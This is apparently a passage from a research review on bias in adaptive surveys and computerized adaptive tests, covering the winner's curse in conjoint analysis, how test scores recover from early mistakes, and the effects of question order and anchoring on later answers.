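Hauser and Toubia tested the argument on 1,000 simulated respondents who all had the same true preferences. Their weights for ten attributes of a laptop bag were 10, 20 and so on up to 100. Each respondent answered 20 paired comparisons, with random errors that had a standard deviation of 20 points. The method estimated the weight of 10 at 11.8 (18% too high) and the weight of 100 at 111.6 (12% too high).

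The uneven bias also affected estimates of willingness to pay. The price difference between the bags had a true weight of only 20, which the method overestimated by 18%. Because this weight is used to convert points into dollars, the method undervalued the more important features. The most valuable feature was worth $150 to the respondents, but the method estimated $142, so a company that could add it for $145 would wrongly leave it out.

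To isolate the cause, the researchers kept the questions the program had chosen but drew new random errors for the answers, and the bias disappeared. The questions were as balanced as before, but the errors that had influenced their selection were no longer in the data used to estimate the weights. In another set of simulations, with true weights spread between 0 and 100, utility balance led to an average bias of 4.2 points. Removing that criterion from the program cut the bias to 0.1. Allowing only pairs with the same number of features on each side also removed the bias, as expected from the winner's curse argument.

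The bias grew over roughly the first 20 comparisons, then levelled off and had fallen only slightly by the fortieth. Hauser and Toubia expected it to vanish if the program asked all 1,470 possible questions, but Sawtooth recommended about 20, so a survey of that length would stop near the point where the bias was greatest. The convergence results for a correct model give little assurance over so few questions.

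Utility balance can also waste questions. If a respondent answers "no preference" to every pair, the overall size of the weights can't be estimated, because doubling them all fits the answers just as well. In simulations like the first one, the adaptive questions were 26.5% less efficient than a fixed set designed to separate the effects of the features. This problem arises when people answer on a numerical scale. When they choose one product instead, fairly balanced options can make the answers more informative. Hauser and Toubia tested one adaptive method based on such choices and found no comparable bias.

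### The comparison with real respondents

Hauser and Toubia also reanalysed an experiment on real laptop bags, which had randomly assigned 80 people to adaptive questions and 88 to fixed ones. After 16 questions, the estimated weights were on average 42% larger in the adaptive group. The handle appeared to be worth $27.91 in the adaptive group and $15.54 in the fixed group, so a company considering charging $20 for it would reach opposite conclusions depending on which estimate it used.

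However, the two groups contained different people, and nobody knew their true weights. With about 80 people in each group, chance could explain some of the difference. The difference also varied by feature. The weight for the bag's size was five times as large in the adaptive group, while the weight for its logo was about a quarter smaller. Proportionally larger increases for the less important features would have suggested the winner's curse, but the correlation between importance and proportional increase was weak and not statistically significant.

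Green, Krieger and Agarwal had earlier suggested that weights might also be inflated because people try to use the whole answer scale, which would exaggerate small differences between nearly equal products. Their explanation involves a change in how people answer, whereas the winner's curse arises even if people answer the same way throughout. Both effects could have contributed to the 42% difference. The experiment also did not support the hope that close comparisons make people answer more carefully, since the estimated random error was 16% larger with the adaptive questions.

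Hauser and Toubia considered the effects modest in most cases. They put the bias at roughly 12 to 18%, compared with random response error of about 21% of total utility, and expected it to change only decisions that depend closely on the exact weights. The bias may matter more than this comparison suggests for companies that use averages, because averaging over many respondents tends to cancel random errors but not a shared bias.

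### Can the analysis ignore how the program chose its questions?

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, replied that it can if the analysis follows the likelihood principle, which holds that the likelihood function contains everything the data reveal about the unknown weights. This function gives the probability of the data for each possible set of weights. Bayesian analysis follows the principle automatically.

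Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, extended the argument to surveys and recommender systems in which people choose from a series of menus. For a person with preferences θ, the probability of the first three answers and the questions that followed from them is

p(y₀ | x₀, θ) · q(x₁ | x₀, y₀) · p(y₁ | x₁, θ) · q(x₂ | x₀, y₀, x₁, y₁) · p(y₂ | x₂, θ)

Each p is the probability of an answer, and each q is the probability that the program asks a question given the record so far. The program chooses questions using only the record, because it has no access to θ. The q terms are therefore the same for every θ and cancel when we compare one set of preferences with another.

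The handle-and-pocket example shows this, because the averages were biased even though the analysis used every answer. Suppose we instead analyse all the answers together and assume, correctly, that everyone has the same weights. The answers to the first question average 10, the pocket measures 20 and the handle measures 30, so the best-fitting weights are exactly the true ones, 30 for the handle and 20 for the pocket. The bias came from taking each person's first answer at face value before averaging. A questioner with only one respondent can't pool answers in this way, but an accurate prior would have a similar effect by treating an unusually large first answer as partly error.

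One condition of the argument is that the analysis must include every answer that influenced the choice of questions. According to *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix*, the simulation of 1,000 respondents used the initial importance ratings to choose questions but left them out of the estimates. Danaf and colleagues attribute the bias to this omission.

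They demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated people choosing among monthly transport plans. The first two menus were random, and a program picked the later ones to match each person's estimated preferences. Access to public transport was worth $100 a month to them on average. The estimate was $96 when the researchers analyzed the first three menus together, but $191 when they analyzed only the third. The bias shrank as they added later menus, but one of the other estimates was still clearly off after fourteen later menus.

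Omitted answers can't be the whole explanation, though, because the two-feature model omits none and its averages are still biased. Danaf and colleagues show that the estimates converge on the truth as data accumulate, but acknowledge that estimates from little data can be biased.

The other main condition is a correct model of how people answer and, when the analysis pools respondents, of how their preferences differ. This helps explain why Hauser and Toubia found that shrinkage did not solve the problem. Shrinkage methods, such as hierarchical Bayes, are meant to reduce individual errors by pulling each person's estimate towards the population average, but the adaptive questions had distorted the estimates of that average too.

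To see how, suppose that nobody makes errors, half the respondents value the handle at 30 and the pocket at 20, and the other half have the opposite preferences. The second question always asks about the feature that the person values less, so every direct measurement is 20, although each feature is worth 25 on average. An analysis that fits one set of weights to everyone estimates both at 20. In Hauser and Toubia's simulation of people with varied preferences, this kind of analysis underestimated the average weights by 41%. Hierarchical Bayes also significantly underestimated the population averages. This bias is in the opposite direction to the winner's curse, but Hauser and Toubia warned against relying on the two to cancel.

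The example also shows how far the two sides can be reconciled. Someone who says the pocket is 10 points better than the handle and the handle is worth 20 must value the pocket at 30. Each person's two answers reveal both weights exactly, so an analysis that allows people to differ can use the answers without bias. Hauser and Toubia's hierarchical estimates came from a simulation much like their first one, so those estimates probably left out the initial ratings too.

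Hauser and Toubia showed that common ways of analysing adaptive surveys can give biased results. Liu and colleagues replied that a correct analysis can ignore how the program chose the questions. Toubia and Hauser took this reply into account in a later study of wine buyers, using the initial ratings both to choose questions and to estimate preferences. But no analysis can recover information that inefficient questions failed to collect. And if people stretch their answers to fill the scale and the model doesn't account for this, the model is misspecified and Liu and colleagues' argument no longer guarantees good estimates.

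### Adaptive surveys that allow for wrong answers

Polyhedral methods are one alternative to utility balance. They start with every set of weights a respondent might have, and each answer rules out the sets that contradict it. The remaining sets form a many-sided region, and the next question divides this region across its longest direction, where the uncertainty is greatest. Hauser and Toubia recommended the version that uses numerical answers, for which an earlier study had reported a bias of at most 1%.

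The version in which people choose between products was more fragile because, as with elimination in binary search, one mistaken answer could permanently rule out the true weights. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, addressed this by assuming that people choose their preferred product with some fixed probability and otherwise pick one of the others at random. Their program tracks a region for every subset of the answers, including subsets that leave out a possible mistake, and gives each region a probability. The number of subsets doubles with every question, so the program can keep only the most probable ones in a long survey.

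In simulations with eight questions, this program chose questions at least as well as the older version in all 16 combinations of respondent type and estimation method, and significantly better in nine. The researchers then tested it on wine buyers in the United States, Australia and New Zealand, as part of a study of 2,255 people. Respondents answered two sets of questions and later ranked six cases of wine. Most had a small chance of winning a case they had ranked highly. The researchers used the survey answers to predict the rankings.

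In Australia and New Zealand, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.48 with the new adaptive questions and 0.45 with a questionnaire that was tuned in a pretest but was the same for everyone. In the United States, the figures were 0.30 and 0.29. The overall advantage narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Because the main comparison was between adaptive and non-adaptive questions, it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from allowing for response errors. *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires*, by Abernethy, Evgeniou and colleagues, also describes adaptive questions designed to withstand such errors. These questions outperformed earlier methods in simulations and in an online experiment with 500 people.

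Economists use similar methods to measure attitudes to risk and delay. Toubia, Johnson and colleagues, in *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, asked people to choose between pairs of gambles or between smaller payments soon and larger ones later. Their program picked the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most, using a model that allowed for mistaken answers. After the survey, a hierarchical Bayes analysis estimated each person's preferences from everyone's answers.

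They compared this approach with a standard one in which people work through lists of choices. For risk, 16 adaptive questions led to significantly better predictions of what people would pay for eight other gambles, and took about as long as the lists. But the two approaches also used different estimation methods, which may explain some of the improvement. For delay, the researchers used the same estimation method for both. Twenty adaptive questions predicted people's answers about as well as lists containing 75 choices, and took significantly less time.

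Paying people according to their answers could also cause early errors, because someone who knows that the questions adapt could misstate their preferences at the start to get better offers later. The researchers suggest choosing in advance, from all possible questions, the one that will determine the payment, and asking it at the end if it hasn't already come up. They consider the problem more theoretical than practical, especially when people don't know how the program chooses its questions.

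Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*, tested a related method in a representative US survey of 2,000 people, whose payments depended on their choices. In simulations, its estimates were about twice as accurate as those from established methods. In the survey, it took less time than those methods and gave estimates of people's attitudes to risk and delay that were more accurate and more stable over time. The stability is some evidence that early slips don't have large effects, since a person is unlikely to make the same random slip in two separate surveys. It is weaker evidence against a bias built into the method, which could push the estimates in the same direction each time.

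## Do people who miss the first questions of an adaptive test recover?

People who miss the first questions of an adaptive test mostly recover, but not always completely. In simulations of ability tests, people who miss the first one or two questions still get scores that are too low on average after 30 questions, and very able people can still score well below their true level after 45. People who start with lucky guesses end up with scores much closer to their true level. These simulations rarely include a fixed test with the same mistakes for comparison, so they are better evidence that recovery is incomplete than that adaptive testing amplifies early mistakes.

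Adaptive testing is much older than adaptive surveys. Weiss (2011), in *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing*, traces it to Alfred Binet's intelligence test of 1905, in which an examiner moved to easier or harder questions depending on how a child was doing. In modern tests, a computer does this after every answer. These tests are useful for studying early mistakes because researchers can simulate a person of known ability, force a wrong answer and see where the estimate ends up.

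### How the test estimates ability

Modern adaptive tests rely on item response theory, a family of models that give the probability that a person will answer a question (an "item") correctly. The most general of the common versions has four parameters for each item:

P(θ) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the person's ability, usually on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and b is the question's difficulty on the same scale. The discrimination a controls how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises as ability passes the difficulty. The guessing parameter c is the lowest chance of a correct answer, for someone who knows nothing, and d is the highest, for someone of very high ability.

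Under the three-parameter model, the ceiling on the probability of a correct answer is 1, so a very able person should almost never miss an easy item. The two-parameter model also sets the floor at 0. According to *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* (Jian, Buyun and colleagues, 2021), Barton and Lord proposed lowering the ceiling in 1981 and rescored thousands of students on four exams with ceilings of 0.99 and 0.98. They thought the changes in scores were too small to matter in practice, and research on the idea stalled for about 25 years.

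Under the three-parameter model, a person of average ability has a 60% chance of correctly answering an item of average difficulty (b = 0) with a = 1.5 and c = 0.2. Someone at ability 2 has a 96% chance, and someone at −2 has a 24% chance. Lowering the ceiling to 0.98 reduces the chance for the person at ability 2 to 94%.

After each answer, the program re-estimates ability and picks the unused item with the most information at that estimate. Information in this sense is

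I(θ) = P′(θ)² / [P(θ)(1 − P(θ))]

where P′(θ) is the rate at which the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. In the two-parameter model this equals a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the person has an even chance of success. The program therefore favours discriminating items whose difficulty is close to its current estimate. Unlike expected information gain, this score uses a single estimate of ability and ignores how uncertain that estimate is. After one or two answers it may be far off, and the next items will then be too easy or too hard. On the other hand, a large bank contains many items of similar difficulty, so the program can check an earlier result without repeating a question the person might remember.

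Weiss prints the full record of one 40-item test. The person answered the first two items correctly, the second of them the hardest in the bank, and then missed five of the next six. The estimate was 2.77 after the fourth item, 0.36 after the eighth, and 1.67 by the fourteenth, and it finished at 1.55. Weiss concludes that adaptive tests recover quickly from a wrong starting point. But the starting point is only the program's initial guess, which is no longer used in this kind of estimate once the person has given both right and wrong answers, whereas a slip counts as evidence until the end.

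### Why early mistakes do more harm than early luck

In *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, Rulison and Loken (2009) simulated students who, regardless of ability, either got the first two items wrong through careless errors or got both right through lucky guesses. Early mistakes caused the test to underestimate able students considerably, even when it had 45 items. Lucky guesses by weak students caused much less bias. After a poor start, able students' estimates dropped and then kept rising until the test ended, which suggests that they would have risen further with more questions.

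Part of the reason is that the model allows for guessing. Suppose the program is comparing ability 2 with ability −2, using the item described above. A wrong answer is 20 times as likely from the weaker person (76% against 3.8%), but a correct answer is only 4 times as likely from the stronger one (96% against 24%). Three correct answers to items like this are therefore needed to outweigh one mistake, while a single mistake more than outweighs a lucky guess. If guessing were impossible, both ratios would be 20, and one correct answer would offset one mistake.

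With a guessing floor of 0.2, everyone has at least a 20% chance of answering correctly, so a correct answer can be at most 5 times as likely from one person as from another. Wrong answers have no such limit in the three-parameter model. If the item is very easy (b = −2), a mistake is about 200 times as likely from someone at ability −2 as from someone at 2.

Recovery is slower because the program responds to a mistake by lowering its estimate and giving the student easier items. An able student nearly always gets these right, but so would many other people. A correct answer to an item of difficulty −1 is only 1.16 times as likely from someone at ability 2 as from someone at 0. At difficulty 1.5, the ratio is 2.7. The student would need between six and seven correct answers to the easy items to match the evidence from one correct answer to the hard one. The program gives hard items only after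 correct answers to easier ones have raised its estimate.

A weak student who starts with a lucky guess also gets poorly matched items, and missing an item that is far too hard reveals little. But this student's estimate falls faster because wrong answers carry more weight. When an item's difficulty equals the current estimate and the guessing floor is 0.2, a wrong answer pulls the estimate down 1.5 times as strongly as a correct one pulls it up. In *The Effect of Upper and Lower Asymptotes of IRT Models*, Cheng and Liu (2015) derived the general result that early lucky guesses raise an estimate less than early mistakes lower it when the model includes a guessing floor, and that the opposite holds when it includes a ceiling.

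A ceiling of 0.98 limits the damage because even the most able person then has a 2% chance of missing any item. A wrong answer can be at most 40 times as likely from one person as from another. For the very easy item, the ratio falls from about 200 to 19. Rulison and Loken found that this ceiling, together with a prior that pulled less strongly towards average ability, reduced the bias for able students who started poorly because their estimates rose faster afterwards. It also did slightly better than giving less discriminating items first. That remedy was proposed because the most discriminating items otherwise tend to come early, and a mistake on them counts most.

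Other work supports the main finding but leaves some doubt about how much more the first questions matter than later ones. Candell (1988), in *Application of Appropriateness Measurement to a Problem in Adaptive Testing*, simulated tests of 15, 20 and 25 items that began with one to five random answers, and found that they significantly underestimated ability. GMAC's *Guess Again* (2011), from the organisation behind the GMAT business school admission test, placed strings of correct answers at different points in data from a live adaptive test. The effect depended on the length and position of the string, the section of the test and the person's ability, and the results contradicted the popular belief that the first items matter most. But GMAC did not study strings of wrong answers, which we would expect to be more harmful because of the asymmetry.

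### How much of the error remains after 30 questions

Gören, Kara and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Aberrant Responses on Ability Estimation in Computer Adaptive Tests*, simulated 2,600 people, with 200 at each of 13 ability levels from −3 to 3. Each person took tests drawn from banks of 300 items. The researchers scored none, the first, or the first two answers as wrong regardless of ability, using items of medium difficulty. Some tests stopped after 30 items, and others when the standard error of the ability estimate fell below 0.30. They repeated each condition ten times.

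The table gives the root mean square error, which measures the typical size of the errors and gives extra weight to large ones. The average bias is in brackets, and a negative number means the test underestimated people.

| Forced early errors | 30 items, three-parameter | 30 items, four-parameter | Variable length, three-parameter | Variable length, four-parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.358 (−0.007) | 0.369 (−0.010) | 0.338 (0.002) | 0.335 (0.000) |
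| One | 0.419 (−0.110) | 0.419 (−0.086) | 0.412 (−0.140) | 0.375 (−0.104) |
| Two | 0.435 (−0.132) | 0.445 (−0.128) | 0.378 (−0.099) | 0.377 (−0.102) |

With 30 items and the three-parameter model, one forced error raised the root mean square error by 17% and two raised it by 22%. The average bias after two errors was about an eighth of a standard deviation on the usual ability scale. That average is modest, but the forced errors affected people very differently. Scoring a medium item as wrong changes little for someone at ability −3, who would probably have missed it anyway, but someone at 3 would almost certainly have got it right.

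Missing an early question seems to have harmed some people's estimates much more than others'. The mean square error is the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors. One forced wrong answer raised it by 0.047, and the shift in average bias accounts for only about a quarter of that increase. The rest came from greater variation in the errors, as we would expect if the harm was uneven.

Gören and colleagues found that even without forced errors, the tests overestimated people at the bottom of the ability scale and underestimated those at the top, so early mistakes don't explain all of the shortfall among able people. After one forced error in the 30-item test, the four-parameter model was more accurate for people of high ability and the three-parameter model was more accurate for everyone else. After two forced errors, the models performed similarly at all ability levels.

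The four-parameter model's clearest advantage over the three-parameter model was in variable-length tests after one forced error, where its root mean square error was 0.375 rather than 0.412. In the 30-item tests, its root mean square error was the same after one forced error and slightly higher in the other two conditions, although the paper's abstract describes the model as generally more efficient and robust. The comparison is also imperfect because each model had its own bank of items, so the researchers did not score the same answers with both models. In the variable-length tests with the three-parameter model, one early error did more harm than two, which the paper does not explain.

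Variable-length tests were more accurate than 30-item tests in every condition, but they used more items. This fits Rulison and Loken's account, in which estimates are still rising when a test ends.

There is less evidence from real test-takers. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Slip Correction*, Yen, Ho and colleagues (2012) noted that most research on the four-parameter model had used simulations, and they ran an experiment with real examinees. In their experiment, the model reduced the underestimation of ability caused by careless mistakes and made the test more efficient.

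### Would a fixed test have coped better?

The error that remains at the end of these tests is lock-in. Amplification is the further claim that early errors do more damage in an adaptive test than in a fixed one. *A Robust Parameter Estimation Method for Addressing Aberrant Responses* (2026) makes a version of this claim, arguing that adaptive tests are more vulnerable than paper tests because early answers influence which items come next and people can't go back to change their answers. But the figures from Gören and colleagues compare adaptive tests only with one another. To establish amplification, they would have needed to force the same errors in a fixed 30-item test.

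Much of the penalty can arise without any adaptation. Jian and colleagues give an example of a fixed ten-item test, with difficulties from −4 to 4. One person gets the five easiest items right and the rest wrong. Another does the same but also misses the very easiest item. The three-parameter model puts the first person at −0.22 and the second at −1.64, a drop of 1.42 for one mistake. Missing the easiest item makes the person's correct answers to harder ones look like guesses. With a ceiling of 0.95, the estimates are −0.13 and −0.19, so the mistake costs almost nothing. (The lower ceiling doesn't always help. Someone who instead misses the third-easiest item gets −1.44 from the three-parameter model and −1.82 from the four-parameter one.)

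A rough calculation suggests that adaptation may even reduce the harm a slip does to able people in a test of this length. Suppose there is no guessing and every item has a discrimination of 1. The maximum likelihood estimate is then the ability at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. A person at ability 2 who takes 30 items of difficulty 2 should get 15 right. If a slip reduces this to 14, the estimate falls to 1.87. On a fixed test with 30 difficulties spread evenly from −3 to 3, the same person should get between 23 and 24 right, and one fewer lowers the estimate to 1.73. The slip lowers the estimate about twice as much on the fixed test because many of its items are too easy to help measure this person's ability.

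The adaptive figure is optimistic, because after an early mistake the program would use some of its questions on easy items. But even if ten of the 30 questions revealed nothing, the estimate would be 1.80, still closer to the truth than the fixed test's. The fixed test could be more accurate for someone of average ability if all its items had medium difficulty, because they would already suit that person and the adaptive program could only move away from them. The fixed test could also be more accurate when the test is very short, as in the three-question example with price bands.

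Adaptive tests also tend to measure able people more accurately than fixed tests do. Weiss simulated 50-item tests without forced errors. At an ability of 1.8, a fixed test of medium-difficulty items overestimated people by 0.50 on average, while the adaptive test had almost no bias. An early mistake would have to outweigh this advantage before the adaptive test became the worse choice.

Jian and colleagues recount another objection, that very able people rarely miss items of medium difficulty, so the reported bias comes from selecting unusual cases. For the item used above, someone at ability 2 has a 3.8% chance of a wrong answer, and about a 1 in 700 chance of missing two such items in a row. Forced errors are therefore a poor guide to the average harm across everyone who takes a test. Two misses may be more likely for people who are nervous or misread the instructions, because the same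 cause could lead to both. Jian and colleagues reply that the underestimation is a flaw worth fixing however common it is.

### Do the benefits of adaptation survive outside the model?

Nearly all of these comparisons assume that item response theory describes people correctly. Benton (2021), in *Item response theory, computer adaptive testing and the risk of self-deception*, instead tested the benefits of adaptation on real answers from 159 exams. The exams were for GCSEs, A Levels and equivalent qualifications, which students mostly take at 16 and 18. At least 5,000 students had taken each exam, and the median exam had 32 items.

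Benton reconstructed what would have happened if each student had answered only half of the exam, measured by marks. In the adaptive versions, a program chose each item based on the student's recorded answers to the items already selected. In the fixed versions, every student had the same half. One pair of adaptive and fixed versions used a model that estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination, and the other used a simpler model that estimated only difficulty.

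Benton then judged each version by its reliability and its predictive value. Reliability is the model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how far scores reflect real differences rather than random error. Predictive value is the correlation between students' scores and their results in all their other exams, which doesn't depend on the model being right. To make the two measures comparable, Benton converted each into the length of a randomly shortened exam that would do equally well.

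| Half-length version | Equivalent length by reliability | Equivalent length by predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, difficulty and discrimination | 81% | 69% |
| Fixed, difficulty and discrimination | 71% | 66% |
| Adaptive, difficulty only | 65% | 62% |
| Fixed, difficulty only | 59% | 60% |
| Fixed, random items | 51% | 50% |

The better adaptive version was worth ten percentage points more of the exam than its fixed counterpart by the model's own measure, but three points more by predictive value. The raw correlations were 0.785 for the adaptive version and 0.782 for the fixed one, compared with 0.806 for the whole exam. The gap between the two measures mostly disappeared when Benton repeated the analysis with simulated answers that followed the model, so it must have come from some mismatch between the model and real students. The usual checks did not reveal this mismatch, since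 a standard measure of fit was within the recommended limit in 152 of the 159 exams.

One possible explanation is that the program changed what the exam measured. Reliability rises if the selected items correlate closely with one another, which may happen because they test the same narrow part of the syllabus. Knowing that part well would not help students on their other exams.

Benton's results still favour adaptation slightly. The adaptive versions had higher average predictive value than the corresponding fixed ones, and in no exam did adaptation do markedly worse than choosing items at random. Since real students make careless mistakes and lucky guesses, this is some evidence that ordinary slips don't cancel the benefits. The study probably understates what a full adaptive test could achieve, because the program chose from a few dozen items instead of a large bank.

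But the reconstruction did not test the effect of early mistakes, because the students had answered on paper in the printed order, and the program's first item could have come from anywhere in the exam. If nerves make people more likely to make mistakes at the start, the reconstruction would have scattered those mistakes through the adaptive sequence.

### Where the comparison with preferences fails

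Test items have an answer key, which helps a test discount slips. The number of options suggests how often people will guess correctly, and an able person's careless error stands out because it conflicts with correct answers to harder items. Preferences have no answer key, so someone who wants a cheap flight and an expensive hotel may have made a mistake or may simply like good hotels. The asymmetry between mistakes and lucky guesses doesn't carry over directly either, because it depends on people being able to guess the right answer. But an answer that people often give for unrelated reasons should still count for less. If people tend to accept a travel assistant's offers out of politeness, a yes is weaker evidence than a no, and a mistaken early no will take longer to undo than a mistaken early yes.

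Adaptive tests also use calibrated items, meaning that researchers have estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination from earlier test-takers' answers. Benton describes earlier research on a problem much like the winner's curse in adaptive surveys, in which a program that selects highly discriminating items tends to pick ones whose discrimination has been overestimated. A moderate number of bad items may not matter much. In *The (non)impact of misfitting items in computerized adaptive testing* (2022), simulated tests had only slightly more bias when 30% of the items fitted the model poorly. But a language model that invents a question during a conversation has no earlier answers to help it judge how informative a reply is.

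Researchers can sometimes correct scores later by rescoring old answers with better estimates of question difficulty. LEVANTE, a research network that gives adaptive tests to children, points out that this can't change which questions a child received. The same limit applies to eliciting preferences, as it did in the adaptive surveys.

An ability test usually measures one quantity, so every later item helps correct an early mistake. Even for exams, a single quantity is often only an approximation, and Benton had to exclude several hundred exams because they did not appear to measure a single ability. Preferences have more separate parts, so later answers may not help correct an early mistake, as with hostels and quiet in the Lisbon example.

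The simulations assume that ability stays the same throughout the test and that missing the first item doesn't affect how the person answers the second. A real student may lose confidence after a bad start, but missing an easy question doesn't change what they know. Preferences may be less stable, because an early answer can anchor later ones. In that case, the gradual recovery seen in ability tests might not happen at all.

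## Do earlier questions change a person's later answers?

Earlier questions can change a person's later answers, sometimes by a lot. Swapping the order of two questions in a poll has moved the share of people saying yes by 20 percentage points. When a survey asks what people would pay for something, the first price it mentions often shifts their answers at least a third of the way towards that price. The effects seem to be smaller when people know the subject well, and some experiments have found hardly any effect.

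### Question order in surveys

Survey researchers measure order effects with split-ballot experiments, in which they randomly divide a sample in half and ask each half the same questions in a different order. If the two halves' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the order must have caused the difference.

Sometimes later answers move towards earlier ones, which researchers call assimilation. In 1980, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated a Cold War experiment about foreign reporters. They asked some Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to send home the news as they saw it, and 55% said yes. Among people who had just answered the same question about American reporters in Communist countries, 75% did. Most people want access for their own country's reporters, and after saying so they may feel bound to offer the same in return. Neither figure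 is obviously closer to what people really think, because the opening question may have distorted their opinions or reminded them of a principle they hold.

In other cases, later answers move away from earlier ones, which is called contrast. David Moore described an example in a 2002 review of Gallup polls. Gallup asked people whether two Republican leaders, Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, were honest and trustworthy. For Gingrich, 41% said yes when he came first and 33% when he came after Dole. For Dole, 60% said yes when he came first and 64% when he came after Gingrich. People seem to have judged each man partly by comparison with the other.

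Question order can also change who gives which answer without changing the average. Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz (1988) asked students how happy they were with life and how often they went on dates. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first (a correlation of −0.12), but the correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first, presumably because students then had dating in mind when they judged their lives. The link was much weaker when the researchers introduced the questions as a pair, probably because students then took the happiness question to be about the rest of their lives. A questioner that asked about dating first would wrongly conclude that dating matters a great deal to students' happiness.

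Some order effects are regular enough to predict. Wang and Busemeyer (2013) used another of Moore's examples, in which people were asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. Among those who gave a definite answer, 76% called Gore honest when asked about him first, and 66% did when asked about Clinton first. For Clinton, the figure was 53% when he came first and 59% when he came second. But the share who called only one of them honest was about 22% in both orders.

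Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, had predicted this equality from quantum probability, a branch of mathematics in which the order of measurements matters. Wang does not claim that the brain is a quantum computer. The team tested the equality on 70 national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 participants, and on two laboratory experiments. According to Inside Science, it held every time two questions were asked back to back and, as the theory predicts, failed in a survey with a third question in between.

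The equality doesn't give the size or direction of an order effect, though. It also concerns totals over many people, so a questioner can't use it to work out whether a particular person would have answered differently if the questions had come in another order.

### When the first number is arbitrary

An arbitrary number can shift people's answers even when they know it is meaningless. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, such as wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They asked each student whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. The students knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase. Those with numbers in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in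 the bottom fifth. But the students' sense of which product was better was stable, and more than 95% of them valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball.

The other experiments mostly used an unpleasant high-pitched noise, which has no market price. Participants heard a sample and considered whether they would listen again for a specified amount of money. They then stated the smallest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. In one experiment with 132 people, those who had considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40. Everyone asked for more when the noise was longer. The gap between the groups did not close over nine rounds of pricing, even though people heard the noise again whenever they won a round.

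A person's own first answer can also serve as an anchor. In an experiment with longer noises, some people priced 100, 300 and 600 seconds in that order, and others priced them in reverse. The two groups started with fairly similar prices, $3.78 for 100 seconds and $5.16 for 600. They then adjusted up or down from there, since a longer noise had to cost more and a shorter one less. For the same 300-second noise, the group that started with the shortest noise asked for $5.56, and the group that started with the longest asked for $3.65.

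Another experiment tested whether later anchors replace the first. Forty-four students heard three different noises and considered a new amount before pricing each one. The amounts rose for half the students and fell for the other half.

| Noise | Rising group: amount considered | Rising group: average price | Falling group: amount considered | Falling group: average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
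| First | 10¢ | 33.5¢ | 90¢ | 72.8¢ |
| Second | 50¢ | 43.5¢ | 50¢ | 63.2¢ |
| Third | 90¢ | 45.3¢ | 10¢ | 63.1¢ |

By the end, both groups had considered the same three amounts, but the group that started with 90 cents still asked for 18 cents more. If people had treated the amounts as equally good information, their order would not have mattered. The second amount partly reversed the first one's effect on prices, but the third hardly changed them, even though it was at the opposite extreme from the first. People's answers were path dependent even though the questions did not adapt to them.

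Later research found weaker effects than the early experiments did. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis) used the same technique and found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for simple lotteries. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies and found a moderate correlation between the anchor and people's valuations. Financial incentives made no discernible difference.

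The same analysis found stronger effects for anchors that were not random. This matters for a shopping assistant because users are likely to see the budget or price it mentions as relevant. Part of the effect may be reasonable, since people can learn what things cost from a suggested price. The analysis used only each person's response to a first anchor, so it provides little evidence about how long the effect lasts.

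### Why consistent answers can hide an anchor

Looking for contradictions in a person's answers may not reveal an anchor. In the nine-round experiment by Ariely and colleagues, participants who had stated a price then answered whether they would accept five cents less and five cents more. If their answers didn't fit the price, the computer flagged the mismatch and prompted them to reconsider. This made each price consistent with the answers around it, but the gap between the groups remained.

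People's answers were also consistent across noises of different lengths. They asked for more money to hear 60 seconds of noise than 30, and the ratios between their prices were about the same whatever anchor they had seen. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, pick one when a question forces them to, then remember that choice and keep later ones in line with it. Someone who remembered every earlier choice, and accepted that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C, would never contradict themselves. Their consistency would be evidence of a good memory, but their first choice could still have been arbitrary.

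A questioner that assumes independent errors will become more confident as such answers accumulate. Suppose a traveller would pay $100 for a room, but an early mention of $200 has moved every later valuation to around $130. If random error adds or subtracts about $20 each time, the average of 16 answers has a standard error of only $5. The true value is six standard errors from the estimate, so the questioner will treat it as almost impossible. The respondent who repeats the same wrong answer in the eight-cell example misleads the questioner in the same way.

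These experiments revealed the anchor's effect by comparing people who had seen different numbers. A questioner with only one respondent can't make that comparison, but it might still learn something from a different kind of question, because the anchor's influence was fairly narrow. In the longer-noise experiment, the anchor changed people's prices but not where they ranked the noise in a list of annoyances that included missing a bus and having a blood test. However, the effect also occurred without money. When Ariely and colleagues asked people to choose between an unpleasant drink and some minutes of noise, those first asked about three minutes would endure an average of 162 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for those first asked about one minute.

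### When the next price depends on the first answer

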